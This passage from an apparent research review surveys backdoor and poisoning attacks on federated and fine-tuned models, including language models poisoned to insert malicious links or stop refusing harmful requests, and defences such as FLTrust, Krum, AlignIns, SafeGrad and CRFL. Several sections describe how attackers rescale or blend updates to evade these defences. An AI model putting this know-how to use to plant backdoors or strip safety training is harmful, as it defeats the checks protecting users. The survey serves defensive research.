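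Once a backdoor was fully established, it lasted longer after the attackers left in lower-rank adapters. The fixed limit on update size may have affected this comparison, since it could have restricted the larger adapters more.

A low rank may still make a backdoor harder to plant. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters on a small language model to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a system's instructions. Adding 25 poisoned examples, 4.2% of the training set, produced a backdoor that worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed at about 95% or above.

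Lelle also tested whether the backdoor could be detected from the adapters' weights. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the variation in norm between parts of the adapter separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly. On a related model with 7 billion weights, the same measure did little better than chance, because the random starting point affected the norms more than the poison did. Clients in federated training all start each round from the same adapter, which removes that source of variation. Even so, the result suggests that a threshold set on one model may not work on another.

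### Poison in honest clients' data

All the attacks so far required malicious clients, but an organisation that trains on its users' conversations may collect poisoned examples without knowing it. Every client then follows the rules, and the poisoned examples may be spread across all of them.

In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by dividing question-answering data evenly among 25 clients and poisoning 10% of each client's examples. The backdoor made the language model add a malicious link to its answers. They ran four attacks on each of four datasets. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time in 13 of the 16 tests. With Krum, it still did so in 12 of those 13. The median and the trimmed mean also failed in most cases. In related tests, the model began to show the backdoor when only about 2% of the data was poisoned.

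A size limit has little to act on here. Suppose each client's update is

$$g_i = 0.9\,u + 0.1\,v + \text{noise}$$

where $u$ comes from the clean examples and $v$ from the poisoned ones. Clipping or normalisation changes the length of the whole update and leaves the ratio of $u$ to $v$ as it was. Averaging reduces the noise but keeps $v$, because every client sends it. Trust scores don't help much, since they can only favour cleaner clients over poisoned ones and all the clients are equally poisoned.

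Zhao and colleagues did not test FLTrust, but the run with ten malicious clients in *Federated Art Chase* is a close substitute for that test. Those clients trained normally on data that was 20% poisoned, so they sent the server the same updates that honest clients with poisoned data would have sent. In that run, FLTrust reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 54.7% to 50.2%.

ProtegoFed removes the poisoned examples before training starts. Each client computes a gradient for every example, groups similar gradients and sends the centre of its largest group to the server. The server combines these centres into a common reference, and each client keeps only the examples that fall into the same group as that reference. In the 16 tests, the method found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the backdoor's success to zero. ProtegoFed relies on the clients to filter honestly,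 so the server still needs a separate defence against malicious clients.

### Defences for federated language models

Three papers from 2026 propose defences against malicious clients that send adapter updates. Two of them report how older defences performed, but none directly tests an anchored limit.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the Chen behind TrustAggFL) trained three language models with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. In one set of tests, a trigger made a LLaMA model give negative answers. The backdoor succeeded 44–92% of the time with plain averaging and 49–88% with FLAME, depending on the attack. FLAME caught at most 31% of the malicious clients and rejected about half of the honest ones. Adding heavy noise stopped the backdoor completely, but the model then produced nonsense.

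FedGraph looks for clients whose updates are too similar. Attackers share a goal, so their updates tend to point in the same direction more than those of honest clients, whose data varies. The server links clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, describes each client's position in the resulting network and removes the outliers. This cut the backdoor's success rate to zero in the negative-answer tests on LLaMA.

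The paper's claim that success rates consistently fell below 10% is too strong. One backdoor still made two of the three models answer forbidden questions about 20% of the time. Detection also depends on attackers sending similar updates, which they could avoid by training on different data or adding variation to their updates.

Chen and colleagues ignore the length of updates because it varies with each client's data and training settings. Their attackers multiplied updates by only 1.2, so a limit close to the length of honest updates would have shortened them only slightly. The paper cites FLTrust but does not include it in the main comparisons.

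Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, studied malicious clients that trained on harmful conversations so that the shared model would stop refusing dangerous requests. A safety classifier rated 76% of a Llama model's answers to harmful prompts as safe when there were no malicious clients, and 15% when three of the ten clients were malicious. With seven existing defences, including Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FLAME, the rates were between 11% and 21%.

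The server picked three of the ten clients in each round, so at least two of the three were malicious in about 18% of rounds. This made the task harder for defences that rely on an honest majority. An anchored limit would not depend on an honest majority, but the comparison includes no anchored method.

Tao and colleagues instead train a simple classifier on labelled examples of harmless and malicious adapter updates, and use it to give suspicious clients less weight. This raised the approval rate to between 66% and 77%. The provider prepares the classifier in advance, so it needs examples of the attack as well as clean data. The classifier might miss an attack that leaves a different pattern in the updates.

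In *IndexGuard*, the server checks clients without seeing their full updates. Each client reports which parts of its adapter changed most, and the server compares the reports and removes groups that look suspicious. According to the paper's summary, this method detected backdoored clients across several attacks and models and is compatible with privacy-preserving training. The summary does not name the defences used for comparison. The reports do not include the lengths of the updates, so they could not support an anchored limit on their own.

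### Adjusting direction in single-party fine-tuning

Trusted data can also protect a model when only one customer trains it. Some companies fine-tune a language model on examples that a customer uploads. Harmful examples can make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. The company controls the whole training process, so it can correct every gradient instead of judging a finished update.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, use a technique called gradient surgery. At each step, the company computes one gradient on the customer's data, $g_{\text{user}}$, and another on a small set of trusted safety examples, $g_{\text{align}}$. If their inner product is negative, the customer's step would make the model worse on the safety examples. The company then removes the conflicting part:

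$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{user}},\, g_{\text{align}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{align}}\|^2}\; g_{\text{align}}$$

For example, if $g_{\text{align}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{user}} = (-0.5, 2)$, the result is $(0, 2)$. FLTrust would give no weight to an update with a negative cosine, whereas gradient surgery keeps the part that does not conflict. The company then adds $g_{\text{align}}$ to the result, so the trusted examples also train the model directly.

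Yi and colleagues used 100 safety examples and a customer dataset of 1,000 examples, and varied the share of harmful examples in the customer dataset. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that were unsafe.

| Method | 5% harmful | 15% harmful | 25% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.0 | 53.8 |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1 | 24.2 | 37.5 |
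| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

SafeGrad's accuracy on the customer's task averaged 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. SafeGrad also used a different loss, which trains the model to match the original model's full range of responses to the safety examples. Its advantage over simple mixing may therefore come partly from this loss.

A size limit would probably have missed these attacks. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 when the customer's data was clean and −0.16 when all of it was harmful. Even at −0.16, removing the conflicting part shortens the gradient by only 1.3%.

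Gradient surgery can correct only behaviour that the trusted examples test. If a backdoor's gradient is at right angles to $g_{\text{align}}$, the formula leaves it unchanged. For example, a customer could plant a backdoor that makes the model break its rules only after a rare phrase, and the gradient from safety examples without that phrase might not conflict with the backdoor's gradient.

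## Defences that can be added

An attacker can stay within an anchored limit by sending updates of the permitted length, round after round, in directions that the clean data does not test. An operator can make this harder by also having the server fine-tune the finished model on clean data, train on clean data in every round, examine the direction of updates in more detail, or add noise to the model.

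### Cleaning the model after training

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux and colleagues combine a defence against outlying updates with fine-tuning after training. Let δ be the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. They argue that a defence against outliers stops the attack if δ is above some value $\delta_1$, and that fine-tuning removes the backdoor if δ is below some value $\delta_2$. The attacker then needs

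$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

which is impossible if $\delta_2$ is larger than $\delta_1$. The argument gives no way to calculate either value, so only experiments can show whether any room remains for the attacker.

The fine-tuning method comes from work on centrally trained models. It repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, with high peaks at first to disrupt the backdoor and lower peaks later to restore accuracy. On federated models, the method ruined accuracy and left the backdoor in place, so Fenaux and colleagues capped the length of each fine-tuning gradient.

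In the experiments, 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious, trained CIFAR-10 models on equal shares of the images. All clients took part in every round. The trigger was either a patch or a pattern blended into the image. The server fine-tuned the model on 500 or 2,000 images that no client held, equal to 1% or 4% of the training set.

The attacker knows every honest update and the exact settings of the defence. To get past a norm bound, it only has to rescale its backdoored update to the permitted length. With eight malicious clients, this attack succeeded at every threshold tested. Tighter thresholds delayed the backdoor but reduced accuracy by up to 20%.

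Against Krum, which keeps one update per round, the malicious clients all send

$$w' = \lambda\,w_m + (1-\lambda)\,w_b$$

where $w_m$ is the average of their backdoored updates and $w_b$ is the average honest update. They make λ as large as they can without losing Krum's selection. In a test with a single malicious client, λ stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, and Krum selected the malicious update every time.

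The table gives the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning, as a percentage, for whichever of the two triggers worked better.

| Malicious clients | Fine-tuning alone, 2,000 images | Norm bound, 2,000 | Krum, 2,000 | Norm bound, 500 | Krum, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 87.5 | 17.3 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 of 20 | 98.9 | 41.8 | 10.9 | 54.2 | 26.5 |
| 4 of 20 | 91.5 | 68.1 | 19.1 | 57.0 | 17.1 |
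| 8 of 20 | 99.9 | 93.7 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 20.2 |

Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as successful if the backdoor works less than 50% of the time. By that standard, Krum with fine-tuning succeeded in all eight settings (four numbers of attackers, each with two triggers), with either 500 or 2,000 clean images. The norm bound with fine-tuning succeeded in six of the eight settings with 500 images and four with 2,000. The standard is lenient, because a backdoor that works 36% of the time is still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

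Surprisingly, the norm bound did better with less clean data. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a model overfits a small set and overwrites more of what it had learned, including the backdoor. But they also used a looser cap on the fine-tuning gradients in the test with less data, 10 instead of 2, so fine-tuning may have changed the model more. Accuracy with the smaller set fell to between 68% and 76%, compared with about 84% with 2,000 images.

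Krum also has a serious drawback, because it discards the updates from 19 clients in every round. Its final accuracy was 70–76% with 2,000 images and 57–64% with 500. On handwritten digits, Krum with fine-tuning reached at least 97.4%, but a model trained only on the server's 2,400 clean digits reached 94.7%, so federated training added less than four points.

Some of the results also conflict with the premise that small backdoors are easier to remove. Fenaux and colleagues classify model replacement as a large attack and Neurotoxin as a small one. When no defence was used during training, fine-tuning cut the success rate of model replacement to 6% or less but left Neurotoxin's at 99% or more. Neurotoxin's small updates had probably accumulated into a well-established backdoor, while δ measures only a single round. If so, limiting the size of each round's updates does not ensure that fine-tuning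 can remove the backdoor. Krum did stop Neurotoxin during training.

Fine-tuning on clean images also has the same limitation as the anchor update, so it would leave the earlier backdoor in the black corner pixels unchanged. Ding and colleagues' method, which targets rarely active neurons, is better suited to that case.

### Training on server data in every round

Fine-tuning at the end is of little use if attackers have kept the model from learning at all. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues address rounds in which most clients are malicious. The server first gives each update $g_i$ the score

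$$-\langle g_i, \nabla f_0\rangle - \rho\,\|g_i\|^2$$

where $f_0$ is the loss on the server's own data. This resembles the Zeno++ score, but the server does not rescale the updates first, so longer ones lose more points.

The server discards the lower-scoring half of the updates and takes the geometric median of the rest. It then clips the merged result and trains the model on its own data for ten steps. Mai and colleagues set the clipping threshold by hand, at 1 for every round.

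Suppose 12 of the 20 clients in a round are malicious. If every honest update scores higher than every malicious one, the server keeps eight honest updates and two malicious ones, which restores the honest majority that the geometric median needs. However, when 60% of all clients are malicious, about one round in eight has five or fewer honest clients. Even perfect scoring can't produce an honest majority in those rounds, so clipping and the server's own training have to limit the damage.

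Mai and colleagues deliberately gave the server poor data. For the handwritten character task, the server had 900 synthetic images of letters and digits in a cursive computer font. For CIFAR-10, it had 900 photographs from another collection, which contained no frogs, one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Models trained on the server data alone reached only about 22% accuracy on either task.

The clients' data was uneven, and 60% of the clients were malicious. Half of the attackers reversed their updates and rescaled them at random, and the other half trained on wrong labels. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. All versions use the geometric median and clipping.

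| Dataset | No attackers, neither addition | Filter only | Server training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, α = 0.1 | 85.0 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 77.3 |
| Characters, α = 0.3 | 85.8 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 71.4 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.3 | 73.8 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 52.9 |

Neither addition worked alone, but together they restored most of the accuracy on the characters and much of it on CIFAR-10. The result depends on how much weight the server gives its own training. On the characters at α = 0.3, halving that weight cut accuracy from 74.7% to 20.7%. Without attackers, the two additions lowered accuracy slightly, from 71.4% to 67.8% on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1.

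A filter based on direction alone, which rejected every update whose cosine with the server's descent direction was negative, had a more serious problem. It could stop the model from learning even without attackers. In one such setting, accuracy was 61% with the filter and 85% without it. The server's training had moved the model into a local minimum of the server's own loss, where the filter rejected the clients' updates. The filter that discards a fixed half of the updates avoids this problem because it always keeps some of them.

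Mai and colleagues did not test backdoors. A backdoored update trained on mostly clean data may reduce the server's loss as much as an honest client's update and get a high score. The server's own training also has the same limitation as fine-tuning.

### Looking at signs as well as overall direction

FLTrust measures an update's direction with one number, its cosine with $g_0$, and a few large entries can determine most of that number. Suppose an update has 10 entries of size 1, 290 of size 0.05 and 700 equal to zero. If an attacker reverses the signs of half of the 290 small entries, the new update still has a cosine of 0.93 with the original, although only 52% of the 300 nonzero entries keep their sign.

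*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) describes AlignIns, a method that adds a test that can detect poisoned updates. The server finds the majority sign for each weight across all the updates. It then takes the 30% of entries with the largest absolute values in each client's update and calculates the share whose signs match the majority. It leaves out the many tiny entries because their mostly random signs could hide a pattern.

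A second test measures the cosine between each update and the weights of the current shared model. The server removes any client whose value on either test is more than one standard deviation from the median. This excludes both updates that disagree with the majority and those that agree with it suspiciously closely. The server then clips the remaining updates to their median norm and averages them.

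Because the server picks the largest entries separately for each client, an attacker cannot avoid the sign test just by using weights that other clients leave alone. But if honest entries for a weight are exactly zero, as for the black corner pixels, only the attackers' signs count towards the majority, so their updates would match the majority for that weight. The test could still catch them if their overall agreement with the majority became unusually high.

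Xu and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The table gives the backdoor's success rate as a percentage.

| Version | Even data | Uneven data (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test alone | 2.9 | 94.1 |
| Cosine test alone | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Both tests | 2.0 | 47.0 |
| Both tests, then clipping | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Either test was enough on even data, but on uneven data the backdoor still worked almost half the time with both tests in place. Adding clipping reduced its success rate to the level of ordinary mistakes. A size limit can therefore matter a great deal even when the attacker does not boost its updates, although this limit came from the clients and not from clean data.

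Xu and colleagues tested AlignIns against three types of backdoor on uneven data. The attacks' success rates were 1.1–2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2–1.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42–86% and at least 97% without a defence. With no attackers, AlignIns reduced accuracy from 85.1% to 83.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.3% to 59.2% on CIFAR-100. The checks took the server 0.13 seconds per round.

However, making the tests either stricter or looser can weaken the defence. Under an attack that keeps malicious models close to the shared model, the backdoor succeeded 2.3% of the time with the standard settings. When Xu and colleagues tightened the cosine test from one standard deviation to half of one, the rate rose to 63.6%. They suggest that stricter settings can discard honest updates, which would give attackers a larger share of the average. Loosening both tests to two standard deviations raised the rate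 to 81.3%.

They also tested the defence against two attackers who knew about it. One copied the signs of a random honest update, and the other matched the majority sign everywhere. Neither backdoor succeeded more than 2.4% of the time. The second attacker was easy to catch because perfect agreement with the majority is itself an outlier. A better attacker would aim for the median level of agreement, where the tests are weakest.

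AlignIns uses medians and majority signs, so it depends on most clients being honest. Its theoretical guarantee requires fewer than a third of them to be malicious. Xu and colleagues did not compare AlignIns with FLTrust.

### Noise with a formal guarantee

In 2019, Sun and colleagues combined a fixed norm bound with weak noise and tested the combination experimentally. *CRFL* uses clipping and noise to certify predictions. Its server clips the merged model rather than the individual updates, and adds noise in every round except the last.

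To make a prediction, the server creates 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among them on the label. If an attack has moved the model only a short distance compared with the noise, the poisoned and clean models produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies. A label that wins by a large enough margin with one model must therefore also win with the other.

The certificate covers triggers up to a certain size, measured by how far they change an input. When $R$ attackers behave identically, and later honest rounds give no extra protection, the largest covered size is

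$$r = \frac{\sigma}{R\,p\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,q\,L}\sqrt{\frac{E}{2}}$$

Here σ is the noise level, $p$ is each attacker's weight in the average, and γ is the factor by which each attacker scales its update. Each attacker takes τ training steps at learning rate η, and a share $q$ of its examples is poisoned. $L$ is an upper limit on how fast the loss gradient changes with the data, and $E$ grows with the winning label's lead.

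In the default settings for handwritten digits, one of 20 clients is malicious, scales its update by 10 and poisons 5% of its examples. With these settings, the formula gives a maximum trigger size of about 2.0, even when the vote is unanimous. A trigger that puts a white square of 25 pixels in a black corner has a size of 5, so the certificate would not cover it. The experiments used triggers of size 0.1.

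Two attackers would halve the limit to 1.0. A single attacker who poisoned all of its examples would reduce it to 0.1. The server cannot observe the scaling factor or the poisoned share, so it has to assume values for them, and the guarantee fails if the attacker exceeds those values.

The proof also assumes that the attackers poison only one round and that the loss is convex. The loss is convex for the logistic regression used in the experiments, but not for deep networks. In principle, honest training after the attack enlarges the certified size, but with these settings the limit on the model's weights is at least 200 times the noise level, so the gain is negligible over any realistic number of rounds.

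Adding enough noise to stop a strong attack can also make the model much less accurate. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), Fang and Chen attacked CRFL with a backdoor called F3BA. The noise level that defeated the attack in most rounds also reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by nearly half compared with FedAvg.

### Combining these methods with an anchored limit

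These methods all limit update size, but none bases the limit on the length of a clean update. Earlier experiments tested two related combinations that included an anchored limit. Zeno++ added a filter based on clean loss and kept learning when most workers were malicious, but FLTrust remained vulnerable to the adaptive attack when the server's own update was added to its average.

AlignIns would be the easiest of the four to adapt. The server could clip the accepted updates to $\|g_0\|$ instead of their median norm, so the limit would no longer depend on which clients passed the tests. The tests would still need an honest majority. This combination is plausible because clipping made a large difference on uneven data, but $\|g_0\|$ might suit clients with uneven data less well than their own median norm does.

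The norm-bound results of Fenaux and colleagues are the best available guide to how well fine-tuning would work after anchored clipping. An informed attacker can send updates as large as the limit allows, however the limit is set, so a backdoor may well survive fine-tuning when several clients are malicious. An anchor set of 100 examples would also be too small for fine-tuning, since with Krum, final accuracy was about 25 points lower after fine-tuning on 100 images than on 500.

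Server training could interfere with an anchored limit, because training the shared model on the anchor set every round would shorten $g_0$ sooner and so tighten the limit for every client. The server could divide its clean data into one set for training and another for measuring $g_0$, but it would then need more data.

Noise has the clearest mathematical connection to an anchored limit, because the limit already restricts how far an attack can move the model. Suppose a share $m/n$ of the clients attack in the last round only. With clipping at $c\,\|g_0\|$ and a plain mean, they can shift the model by at most $2\,(m/n)\,c\,\|g_0\|$ compared with an honest round. By the voting argument in *CRFL*, a unanimous vote is safe if

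$$2\,\frac{m}{n}\,c\,\|g_0\| \ \le\ 1.23\,\sigma$$

This condition does not depend on the trigger, the attacker's scaling factor or the share of poisoned data, and the loss need not be convex. However, it requires a lot of noise. With one malicious client in 20, $c = 1$ and $\|g_0\| = 2$, σ must be at least 0.16 for each weight. For a digit classifier with 7,850 weights, the noise vector would have a length of about 14, while CRFL clips the entire model to a length of 3 in the round of the attack. At CRFL's own noise level of 0.01, the anchor update could have a length of at most about 0.12.
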